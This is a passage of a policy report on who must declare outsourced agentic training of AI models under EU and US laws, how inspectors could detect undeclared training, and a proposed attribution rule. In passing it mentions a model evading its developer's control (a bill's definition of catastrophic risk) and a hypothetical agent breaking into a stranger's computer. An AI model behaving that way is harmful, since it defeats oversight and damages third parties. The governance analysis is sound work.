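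Under the bill, making a model available to a third party mainly so that it can develop or evaluate the model is not "deployment", so Alder could send Birch the weights without triggering the duties that come with a release. The bill's definitions of a developer don't mention contractors. Its express rule on subcontractors applies to the independent organisations that would assess very large developers. These organisations would have to name their proposed subcontractors when applying for a licence.

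The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. That makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will grow past 10²⁶ operations. But if agentic training came to need less computing, the department could not lower the threshold to keep covering it.

#### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, on 19 November (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

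*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the best short comparison of the MONITOR and SAFE proposals. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or outside use, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The comparison deals with the regulator's powers and gives no computing threshold or definition of an affiliate for either proposal, so it doesn't establish whether either would cover Alder or Birch.

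The powers still affect outsourced training in different ways. Under MONITOR, the company that wants to release the agent has to seek approval. Alder couldn't avoid this by having Birch train the agent, unless the bill's method of counting computation meant the finished model didn't qualify as an advanced model. Independent organisations would assess the agent, and they could test what it does without knowing who trained it.

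Under SAFE, evaluators based at Alder would see the finished agent, but the training logs might be at Birch. The liability rule would also give people a reason to dispute which company counts as the developer. If the agent broke into a stranger's computer, Alder could blame Birch's choice of rewards, Birch could say it had followed Alder's specification, and the stranger would want to sue whichever company had more money. A reporting law gives outsiders much less reason to litigate who the developer is.

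SAFE also comes closest to covering the supply of training materials. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to set limits on the growth of capabilities "or on inputs to the development of frontier models". Inputs could include purchased environments and a contractor's computing power as well as the developer's own chips. If CAISI defined inputs by the model they were used to develop, Alder couldn't avoid a limit by having Birch buy them. Most of SAFE's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

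### The example under each law

The table gives the result for the original example, in which Birch is Alder's subsidiary and trains the model for Alder. It leaves out MONITOR and SAFE because their results would depend on definitions that the comparison doesn't give.

| Law or bill | Has Alder crossed a threshold? | Has Birch? | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, it passed 10²⁵ alone | Not as a provider, because the work was for Alder | Little in this case |
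| California SB 53 | Probably not, at 8 × 10²⁵ | Probably not, at 3 × 10²⁵ | Whether Alder "initiated" Birch's run or used its computing power |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | Probably not | Who has "trained" a model that two companies trained in turn |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Unclear | Unclear | Whether either company may or must count the other's run |

If Birch were independent but still working for Alder, every answer in the table would be the same. The American texts count a subsidiary's revenue or spending but leave unclear whether its computation counts, and the EU's test depends on whom Birch was working for.

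### Agentic training as a category

Neither these laws nor the July text of FRONTIER requires a developer to report agentic training as such. The American texts mostly address what a finished model might do autonomously. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, includes cyberattacks "with no meaningful human oversight" and a model that evades its developer's control. A developer would have to assess those dangers but would not have to report which tasks and rewards had taught the model to act. California's law and FRONTIER mention reinforcement learning only as computation to add to the total.

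The EU requires more information about training. Annex XI of the AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the training methods, main design choices, data and computation used. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. If Birch did the agentic training, Alder would need enough of Birch's records to describe it. The provider must also publish a summary of its training data, and the Commission's template has an entry for synthetic data that AI models generated for the provider or on its behalf. Recordings of another company's agent should normally appear there if Alder commissioned them.

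Another annex lets the Commission consider a model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk, even if it falls below the 10²⁵ threshold. Autonomy can therefore bring a smaller model under the stricter rules, but Annex XI has no separate heading for the training that produced that autonomy. Alder could write that it had used reinforcement learning to improve performance on software tasks, and this description would fit both a model that suggests single lines of code and one that works alone for a day.

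## How could undeclared outside training be found?

Suppose Birch trains Alder's model to act as an agent, and Alder leaves this out of its declaration. An inspector would have to look for evidence at both companies, at their banks and cloud providers, among their staff and in the finished model.

### Contracts and payments

The contract is probably the most useful document, because it should specify what Birch had to deliver and who keeps the training logs. But an inspector who has never heard of Birch can't ask for it. To find undeclared vendors, the inspector can compare the payees in Alder's accounts with the vendors Alder declared. Banks hold their own records of the same payments, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on Alder alone.

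Payments are a poor measure of the work, though. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, so $1 million might buy 1,000 ordinary tasks or only 200 to 250 exclusive ones. An invoice also doesn't show whether Alder trained a model on the tasks or only tested one. Some payments would be too small to notice, since Shen and colleagues trained a coding agent for about $2,000. Individual researchers at some AI companies also make their own deals, and a developer that makes recordings with a free, open model pays no vendor.

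### Computing records

A cloud company's usage records are good evidence of a very large training run. At the chip speed assumed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months. Training Shen and colleagues' agent took 40 chip-days, which the same 10,000 chips could supply in about six minutes, so it would look like any other small job in the records.

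Purchased trajectories leave even less evidence. Suppose Birch sells Alder 50,000 recordings of 32,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to train on them once, or less than four chip-days. Birch may have used far more computation to train the agent that made the recordings, but it did so earlier and on other machines.

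Research on verifying AI agreements has focused more on large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways to check whether large-scale development and deployment follow the rules, grouped into six layers. One method would measure computation with analogue sensors on the chips. The paper also extends checks on training to the large-scale running of finished models, which is relevant here because Birch makes recordings by running a model, not by training one. Still, a batch of 50,000 recordings might be too small for a system designed for large-scale work to detect.

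Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. They write mainly about agreements between states but suggest that the same approaches could help regulate companies. For outsourced training, inspections would depend on knowing which buildings to visit. Full access to Alder's data centres would reveal little if Birch had done the work in an undeclared, rented one.

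### Logs of data and weights

A good training log lists the files the training program read, where they came from, the scores and the saved copies of the weights. It shows what a model learned from more directly than any other record, but the developer writes it and could leave things out.

An inspector can check part of a training log by repeating the training it records. The inspector loads one saved copy of the weights, runs the next stretch of training on the listed data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two agree closely, the log is probably accurate for that stretch. The inspector needs the original data, as well as software that gives nearly the same result each time. The check does not cover anything that happened before the first saved copy. If Birch did the training, Alder's log might begin with a finished agent, and the inspector would need to ask where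 those weights came from.

### Staff and contractors

People can often explain what the records leave unclear, such as whether a team used Birch's environments for training or testing. Whether they dare to explain it depends partly on the law.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects only employees whose contracts come under California law. It protects all of them when they report violations of SB 53, but when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 doesn't require developers to declare agentic training, so an engineer without those responsibilities who disclosed it might have no protection under this law.

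Contractors are in a weaker position. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill protected large developers' contractors, but the final law refers to employees. However, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies liable as joint employers. A lawyer recruited by a vendor to work inside OpenAI's own data platform might therefore have a claim to protection, though a programmer on Birch's premises would probably find protection harder to claim.

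A federal bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Introduced in May 2025, it would cover independent contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes extending the bill to anyone who has access to a system under a written agreement. That would include Birch's engineers if Alder had given them such access to its model. AIWI also wants to stop employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports. The bill, like the other federal bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

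Even a well-protected witness may know only a small part of what happened. For example, someone who writes tasks for a vendor may not know which developer ordered them or how the developer used them.

### Matched declarations

An inspector could also compare Alder's report of its purchases with Birch's report of its sales. When only one company reports a delivery, or the figures differ, the inspector knows whom to question. The method fails if neither company reports the delivery.

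The Chemical Weapons Convention has used this method for decades. It bans chemical weapons but allows trade in chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Companies report their imports and exports to a national authority, which adds them up by chemical and by country. Each state sends its annual totals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which compares the exports one state reports with the imports its trading partner reports.

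The declared figures for transfers usually don't match. OPCW (2025) reports that states declared 807 transfers above the reporting thresholds for 2023, and that 567 of them (70%), involving 89 states, showed discrepancies. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, gives 75% for that year, but the OPCW's own counts support the lower figure. The rates in *MATCH 2.0* for the six previous years range from 66% to 74%, so 2023 was not unusual.

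#### Why the figures differ

Most of the known causes of discrepancies are mundane. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes typing mistakes, litres entered as kilograms, and "1,500 tonnes", which means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can appear in different years' reports. Some companies report the weight of a whole mixture instead of the controlled chemical in it. States also set different thresholds for what their companies must report. The OPCW reviewed the discrepancies for 2015 and found that differences in national rules and data collection methods were the most common causes, according to its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017).

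The guidance gives an example in which state A reports exporting 55 tonnes of a chemical to state B, which reports importing 20. The gap of 35 tonnes is above the 30-tonne threshold for that class of chemical, so the OPCW writes to both states. State A then finds that it had recorded 20 tonnes of a different chemical under the wrong name, and corrects its figure to 35 tonnes, which reduces the gap to 15. The OPCW no longer counts the gap as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

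Resolving a discrepancy can take several months to more than a year, and Vestergaard and colleagues found that some authorities never get a reply from the other country. Stimson Center's *Reconciling Discrepancies in the International Trade of Dual-use Chemicals* (2023) also reports that some authorities need another ministry's permission to investigate. A real diversion would be hard to pick out among hundreds of innocent errors each year.

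Declarations match much more often for the most dangerous chemicals. States declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and both the sending and receiving states reported 28 of them. These declarations are easy to match because the transfers are small and rare, and because states must notify the OPCW of them in advance.

#### Matching purchases of training data

Reports on training data would produce similar errors. If Birch delivers one copied website with 500 tasks, Birch might report 500 items and Alder one. If Birch delivers in December and Alder starts training in March, they might report the data in different years. If Mercor resells another company's environments, the maker might name Mercor as its customer while the developer names Mercor as its supplier, and neither report would connect the maker with the developer. Chains of sales cause the same problem in the chemical trade,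 because some companies report where the contracting parties are instead of where the goods went.

The chemical record suggests that Alder and Birch should report each delivery separately, soon after it happens and under a shared reference number. Annual totals would be less work to file but much harder to reconcile. Reporting each delivery seems feasible at least at the top of the training-data market, where a few vendors serve a handful of large developers, but it would be harder with thousands of small purchases.

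### Testing the finished model

Some tests of the model itself can help establish whether it was built from another model or learned from another model's outputs, which are separate questions.

#### Shared weights

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether two models share an ancestor by looking for shared mistakes. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep those on which the source model chooses the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom chooses that answer. They put the best 40 to the suspect model in four different orders, which gives 160 answers. The score is the share of these that repeat the source model's mistakes.

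The team tried this on 56 public models, in seven groups of relatives from five model families, comparing 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With false alarms capped at 1%, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs, while the best of four older methods found 19.4%. Much of that gap came from the way chat systems reformat questions. When the researchers removed the formatting from every model, the best older method found 81.6% and the new test found 89.8%.

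Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many wrong accusations if true cases are rare. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 pairs, of which ten are related. The test would find about nine of the ten and flag about ten unrelated pairs, so more than half the accusations would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the test as the sole basis for enforcement. They didn't test it against developers who try to avoid detection, and their largest models had only 14 billion parameters.

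Such tests can also fail after heavy retraining. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that extensive changes can make a model too different from its parent for a test to link them. Cursor's Composer 2 might be hard to link to its base model, Kimi, because Cursor added so much training.

The main limit for outsourced training is that shared weights can show which base model an agent came from, but not who did the later training. If Birch trained Alder's own model, the test would only connect the agent to Alder's base model, which nobody disputes. The test would also be unlikely to identify the maker of purchased recordings. Zhang and colleagues' set of models includes a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs, which they count as a relative of Mistral only.

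#### Learning from another model's outputs

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, address the second question. They compare a model with an earlier version of itself. For a text written by a possible teacher, they calculate

f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_R is the earlier version's average error in predicting the text and ℓ_S is the later version's. Suppose the error on Birch's text falls from 1.2 to 0.7, while the error on another company's text falls only from 1.2 to 1.1. The scores are 0.5 and 0.1, which suggests that the later model learned from Birch's. The test reports distillation only if the gap between the two highest scores is large enough and two separate sets of questions point to the same teacher.

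The researchers trained 19 models on the outputs of known teachers, and the test detected 13. It detected all 12 whose teachers were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, but only one of the seven whose teacher was an ordinary Llama model. It also detected six of seven publicly released models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The test produced no false positives when the researchers set the threshold using other students of the same teachers. When they set it without any examples from the teacher in question and then removed that teacher from the list of candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

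The method needs an earlier version of the model, the probabilities that both versions give to each token, a list of suspected teachers, and the teacher's full reasoning. When the test used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it failed to identify DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of any of the models. That would be an obstacle if the teacher were a commercial system that hides its reasoning, but Birch could supply its own agent's complete recordings. The experiments covered a single teacher in the last stage of training, mostly with mathematics and reasoning problems, so the error rates may not hold for an agent that learned from several vendors and then went through reinforcement learning.

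A vendor could also mark its recordings in advance. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes hiding an unusual association in the text, such as a set answer to an odd question. A model trained on the text tends to give that answer, and in most of the reported settings five queries were enough to detect the training. Further training can weaken the mark, and the method works only if the vendor cooperates.

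An inspector could use a positive result from any of these tests to decide which records to ask for, but would still need the records. In November 2018, OPCW inspectors detected a controlled chemical at a Syrian research centre. Six years later they still couldn't close the case, because Syria had not given them the technical information needed to explain the finding.

### Keeping rivals' plans apart

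A large vendor's records would help an inspector check several developers at once, but they would also reveal what each developer is planning. A leak, or an inspector who later took a job at a competitor, could harm all of the vendor's customers.

The OPCW deals with part of this problem by limiting who sees what. It advises states to use a code instead of the other country's name when they discuss a discrepancy by email, and to send the details through a secure system. Annual totals also keep individual sales out of the declarations, but they make errors harder to trace.

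The Stimson Center's project tested a shared ledger as an alternative. Buyer and seller each enter a transfer, and the software flags differences before anyone adds up the totals. Each participant sees only what its permissions allow, and a correction appears beside the original entry instead of replacing it. The ledger protects entries with hashes, short codes calculated from the data that change if the data is altered. Alder and Birch could use the same technique and each file a hash of the dataset at delivery. If the hashes matched, the regulator would know without opening the file that both had reported the same one, but not whether they had described it honestly.

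The project tested the ledger with 49 real chemicals but fictional countries and companies, so it doesn't show that competitors would trust such a system with real orders. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) suggests a more limited form of disclosure for a test that depends on the order of a model's training data. A developer could reveal the order of some public documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and keep the rest secret. That would help to show whether another model was derived from the developer's, but not which vendors had supplied the developer.

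Secrecy also makes discrepancies harder to resolve. Vestergaard and colleagues found that laws protecting business information prevent many national authorities from working directly with their own chemical companies. A regulator of AI training would face the same difficulty if it knew that Alder's and Birch's reports differed but couldn't tell Alder what Birch had reported.

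## What would an attribution rule for AI training need?

Evidence of Birch's work helps a regulator only if the law required someone to declare that work. No existing law contains a complete rule for deciding who must declare it. The table sets out one possible rule for a developer's declaration about a single model, and marks which parts come from existing law and which are new.

| Part | Rule | Origin |
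|---|---|---|
| Activities | A published list fixes which kinds of work count | The nuclear Additional Protocol uses lists. The entries here are new |
| Links | Listed work counts if the developer's corporate group did it, or if the developer controlled it, commissioned it or received the result | Existing law has tests for ownership, control and work on another's behalf. Receipt as a separate link with a lighter duty is new |
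| Computation | The developer adds the operations of everyone who trained the model with it or for it | The EU adds up a model's computation in a similar way. Giving two totals is new |
| Knowledge | The developer answers for what it knew and what a set of required questions would have revealed | The standard comes from export control. The questions are new |
| Contracts | Suppliers accept record-keeping duties and pass them down | EU data protection law and US nuclear safety rules |
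| Vendors | Vendors report large deliveries to the regulator themselves | Adapted from chemical trade declarations and nuclear safety rules |
| Minimum size | The size of the starting model or teacher decides whether the rule applies | New |
| Acquisitions | A buyer takes over the declarations for models still in use | New, apart from the 90-day deadline, which comes from export control |

### The activities

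LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without a way to determine what belongs in the category. That favours a list over a general phrase like "agentic training". Some entries would be training steps, which change a model's weights: reinforcement learning on tasks with tools, imitation of recorded agents, and mixtures of the two. Others would be supporting work, such as making recordings, building environments and graders, or running the model while it attempts tasks, as Fireworks did for Cursor. The list would not include renting out chips. Alder would describe the training steps in detail, but for supporting work it would name only the firm, the dates and the material.

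Ordinary code is harder to cover, because any repository with tests can become a training environment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem with ordinary parts in reactors. Under its *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, a commercial part falls outside the reporting rules until a firm checks it and accepts it for a safety function. That firm must then report defects. By analogy, a GitHub repository would join the list only when someone adapted it for training, and whoever adapted it would report it.

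The alternative to a list is a general definition that covers anything intended to make a model act on its own. It would be harder to get around with a new technique, but it depends on the purpose of the work, which a vendor often doesn't know. A list, however, goes out of date as new techniques appear. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several ways of building on earlier training that thresholds can miss, including model expansion and two techniques related to distillation, "kickstarting" and "reincarnation". The regulator would therefore have to be able to add entries without waiting for a new statute.

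### The links

The rule needs all four links, with duties that match what Alder can find out. A rule that only made developers declare everything they received, whether weights or data, would demand too much of Cursor, which can't reconstruct how Moonshot trained Kimi. It would also miss some training. OpenAI's fine-tuning clients never received the weights they had paid to train, and a subsidiary could train an agent and run it for Alder as a service without handing anything over.

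For ownership, Alder's group would include its ultimate parent and every company in which that parent holds at least 50%, so sister companies would count. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) already applies chip controls by ultimate parent, wherever the subsidiary is. Alder would have to produce full records of any listed work a group company did on its model. Work on other models would go in those models' declarations, so SpaceX would not have to list everything Cursor trains each time it declared a version of Grok.

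Under a test adapted from American banking law, Alder would be presumed to control any firm in which it held at least 25% of the equity, voting or not, but could rebut the presumption by filing its contracts and details of its board rights. Alder would also be responsible for any project in which its own staff directed the training, whatever its shareholding, as in *Bestfoods*. A developer might prefer a rule based only on a fixed percentage. That would be easier to apply, but a 50% threshold, for example, would exempt a 49% owner that directs the training.

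#### Commissioned work

The American tax credit for research offers a useful test for work done on another company's behalf, because the law has to decide whether the customer or its contractor gets the credit. National Law Review's *The IRS Achievement* gives the example of a car maker that pays another firm for battery research. The car maker gets the credit if it made the agreement before the work began, has a right to the results, and must pay even if the research fails. According to Tax Notes, lawyers call the provisions for customer and contractor "mirror image" rules because they are meant to let only one side claim the credit.

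The tax rule's requirements of prior agreement and a right to the results would work well for training, but its payment condition would not. If Alder paid Birch only when the agent reached a target success rate, the rule would attribute the training to Birch, so Alder could avoid the declaration by choosing a success fee. Both parties to a research contract want the tax credit, but each party to a training contract would be happy to leave the declaration to the other. The model rule therefore drops the payment condition. It also counts a detailed specification as an agreement even if nobody signed anything, in line with the Lithuanian data protection case.

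The IRS tax regulations also consider who keeps rights in the work. A firm that does research for others but retains substantial rights can count some of the expense itself. A training rule should not copy this either. Birch might keep the right to reuse its environments, but the agent it trained would be no less Alder's.

Companies would object to reporting the same run two or three times. Tax law avoids similar duplication by choosing one claimant. Similarly, under the model rule, the company that releases the model files the full account, and everyone else files a short confirmation under the same run number. The remaining duplication lets an inspector compare the accounts. If two companies train a model together, as SpaceX and Cursor did, they would have to agree on which one files the full account. If they couldn't agree, both would have to file it.

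#### Receipt

Because receipt covers the most cases, it requires the least of the developer. Alder would name whoever supplied the weights or recordings, give the date, and repeat what the supplier told it about any agentic training, but would not have to reconstruct that training. For Composer 2, Cursor would have named Kimi K2.5 and said that model could already work as an agent.

Even this duty could become unmanageable, because Kimi's makers may have used other models' outputs, the makers of those models may have done the same, and the web now includes a lot of text written by agents. The model rule therefore limits the duty to one step back. Alder names its supplier, and the supplier's own declaration, if it owes one, covers the step before. EU food law traces ingredients this way. The record will stop at any supplier that owes no declaration, such as a foreign developer that gives its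 weights away, but the regulator would at least know where it stopped.

The duty would also have to apply to recordings that have been repackaged. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 chip rule covers American chips even after someone builds them into a foreign product, however small a part they are, if anyone making a later transfer knows of the forbidden use. The same approach could apply to recordings that a vendor rewrites as prose or mixes into a larger collection. The knowledge condition would prevent a single agent's log among a million web pages from making the whole collection declarable. The duty would still cover a vendor that disguises recordings and a developer that knows about it.

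### Adding up the computation

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the most useful published account of what to count. It defines a developer so that the term can include several legal entities in formal partnership, to stop companies from splitting one project among them. It proposes counting a developer's own activities, its purchases and its partnerships, including the training of a teacher model. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of its teacher model, R1.

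Adding Birch's operations to Alder's, whether Birch is a subsidiary or a contractor, would close the gap in the American state laws, which may cover neither company when only their combined total passes the threshold. A US export provision for data centres, reproduced by CustomsMobile, is a precedent for adding up a group's resources. It measures the chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". Read literally, those words leave out sister companies, so a drafter would have to add them.

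Free resources are harder to deal with. Suppose Alder starts from an unrelated developer's open model, trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and adds 3 × 10²⁵. Casper and colleagues would count only Alder's addition, because records of open models are often impossible to find and anyone can use the models. Aguirre's method would count all 1.2 × 10²⁶. The smaller figure is better for establishing who did the work, and the larger one is better for estimating how capable the finished model is. The model rule therefore requires both, with estimates where necessary. Casper and colleagues suggest an exception for models the same developer has released recently, such as in the previous six months. Otherwise Alder could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

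They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and computation, since work by people costs money but uses almost no computation. A thousand expert tasks at $2,000 each would add $2 million to Alder's costs and almost nothing to its computation.

Adding up figures from several companies creates more chances for error, and nobody can yet check the totals independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures. None has a technical way to check whether a developer has avoided a threshold by spreading training "across reporting boundaries". For outsourced training, the best available check is probably to compare the developer's total with its contractors' bills.

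### What the developer must know

Under strict liability, as in the suspended affiliates rule, Alder would be responsible for files it couldn't inspect. If the rule covered only what Alder actually knew, Alder would benefit from not asking questions.

The model rule takes its standard from export control, where knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and adds a fixed set of questions that Alder must ask before it buys:

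- Who made this material, and who else worked on it?
- Does it contain recordings of an agent using tools, in any form?
- Which model made them?
- Who has the logs, and for how long?

An attribution rule should list warning signs that prompt further inquiry. In January 2025, BIS added one for companies that provide computing to help train certain powerful models for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, but warning signs would also suit training declarations. Obvious ones would be a seller that won't name the maker of its recordings and a supposedly plain text model that handles tools well.

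Foreign suppliers may be unable to answer. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) warns that the GDPR and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit exporters from obtaining the ownership data that the affiliates rule requires. Alder could face the same obstacles, so it should be allowed to answer "unknown". The regulator would then treat the model as if it had received agentic training. A developer that openly builds agents would lose nothing, but one that wants to sell its model as a tool would have a strong reason to choose suppliers that can answer.

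If Alder asks which model made Birch's recordings and Birch lies, Birch should bear the penalty. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) includes among its questions for policymakers whether a rule places responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a problem most cheaply. Here that party is Birch, which can check in minutes, while Alder might need months of testing and could still be wrong.

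### Contracts and vendors' reports

Alder questions only the firm it deals with, so the duty can reach Birch's subcontractors only if each contract passes it on. Since January 1978, according to the NRC's *Procurement Documents*, anyone subject to the rules on defects has had to state in each relevant purchase document that those rules apply. This takes one sentence, and a supplier several steps down the chain can't later claim it didn't know. EU data protection law goes further and requires each processor to impose its own duties on the next.

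The model rule would require both, and would add a new term requiring Birch to deliver the training logs with the weights. A right to ask for the logs later is of little use if Birch has closed or changed owners by then. Large platforms might refuse such terms from a small client, so the statute would have to impose them on platforms directly.

Contracts don't help when Alder and Birch both prefer to stay silent, so vendors would also have to report large deliveries to the regulator. Each report would give the customer, the date, the general kind of material and a hash of the files. Vendors would not have to report how the customer used the material, because they usually don't know.

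Most environment companies are small and would probably complain about the work, but they would have few reports to file. Kourabi and Patel found that nearly all environment companies had no more than three customers. A vendor with three customers, each taking one delivery a quarter, would file 12 short reports a year. Legal advice would probably cost more than the reports themselves, which supports using a standard form and light penalties for honest mistakes. Exempting small vendors altogether would let Alder avoid the reporting by buying everything from firms of 15 people. It makes more sense to exempt small deliveries, and to add together what one customer buys from vendors under common ownership.

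The objection about trade secrets is stronger, because a leak would show rivals what a developer was buying. A report that says only "Software engineering, 500 tasks" would reveal less than a description of the tasks, and an inspector would open the files only if the two sides' reports disagreed. These limits would reduce the harm from a leak but wouldn't prevent one. A government that can't protect even these short reports should not collect them.

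### A minimum size

Any exemption for small training runs would defeat the rule's purpose, because Shen and colleagues trained their agent for about $2,000. The model rule therefore bases its minimum on the compute used to train the starting model. If that exceeded 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, any agentic training on the model counts, whatever it costs. The same applies if a teacher model exceeded the threshold, because a small student can gain much of a large teacher's ability.

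The rule would cover a lot of people. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and even more would exceed 10²⁵. Many will presumably have open weights that anyone can adapt. To spare students and hobbyists, the rule would exempt models that their makers neither release nor use commercially. Small companies would file one page naming the starting model, any teacher model and the method. Colorado's SB 205 similarly extended developers' duties to companies that intentionally and substantially modify an AI system, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

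A minimum based on performance would stay relevant longer than one based on operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, so old models drop out as the frontier moves. But someone has to test a model before knowing whether the rule applies, and a developer could dispute the tests. Operations are a cruder measure, but a company can estimate them before training starts.

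### Acquisitions

If Alder bought a company, it would have 90 days to take over the declarations for every model the company still offered or used, the same period that BIS gave existing data centres in November. Training done before the purchase would stay in the records under the company that did it. Alder would have to preserve the logs and report any gaps, but it would be liable only for gaps it had caused. Agentic training after the purchase would count as the group's own.

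A developer shouldn't be able to avoid declaring agentic training by buying the company that did it. Suppose Alder publishes a base model, an apparently independent firm turns it into an agent, and Alder buys the firm four months later. The two may have had an unwritten agreement. The model rule would treat agentic training on Alder's own model in the six months before a purchase as commissioned work unless Alder showed otherwise. The six-month period comes from Casper and colleagues' exception for recent releases, and there is no particular reason to prefer it to nine months.

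If buyers inherited unlimited liability for a company's past training, they would avoid companies with poor records, which are the ones a regulator would most want careful owners to take over. But buyers could let the records disappear if they inherited no responsibility at all.

### Six cases

In the table, Alder is the developer, and the last column gives the main way in which the rule reaches too far.

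| Case | Link | What the companies declare | Where it reaches too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's wholly owned subsidiary runs the training | Ownership, and usually on-behalf-of | Alder gives a full account with both companies' computation | Hardly anywhere, if the subsidiary's other models stay out |
| Alder owns 49% of a vendor | Presumed control, and on-behalf-of for work Alder ordered | Alder files its rights in the vendor and full records of work on its own model | Alder must explain a stake that may give it no power |
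| A vendor sells one environment to five developers | Receipt | Each developer names the vendor and its own use, and the vendor reports five deliveries | A developer that only tests its model also has to file |
| A platform trains a client's weights | On-behalf-of | The client gives the tasks and rewards, and the platform confirms the run | A bank that teaches a large model to use one internal tool has to file |
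| A contractor returns only trajectories | Receipt, and on-behalf-of if Alder ordered them | Alder declares its imitation run and the model that made the recordings | Text collections that contain agents' output by accident |
| An independent firm turns open weights into an agent, and Alder later buys it | Receipt for the firm at first, then ownership for Alder | The firm declares the training, and Alder takes over that declaration | Alder must look for records that may never have existed |

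The 49% case would raise the sharpest dispute over secrecy, because the vendor may also work for Alder's competitors. Under the model rule, Alder neither declares that work nor sees the records. The vendor reports those deliveries to the regulator, and the competitors declare what they bought. An ownership test that attributed all of the vendor's work to Alder could not separate the work done for competitors from the work done for Alder.

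When a contractor returns only trajectories, the rule doesn't cover the contractor's earlier training. If Alder orders 50,000 trajectories from an agent that Birch trained last year for other customers, Alder has commissioned only the trajectories. Alder names the agent, and Birch is responsible for how the agent was trained. Some regulators would want Alder to describe that training too, because the ability came from it. But Alder couldn't do so without Birch's cooperation, and a regulator with power over Birch could ask Birch.

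The bank is the most doubtful entry. A model that looks up account balances is very different from the agents that worry Cohen and colleagues, but the bank would still have trained it on tasks that involve using tools. The regulator could exempt tasks of fewer than, say, ten steps, but a developer could then train a model on nine-step tasks and hope it learned to combine them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

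Many of these provisions exist because the declaration concerns a model, which several companies can help make. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should mainly regulate large developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers. As an example, they suggest covering companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one.

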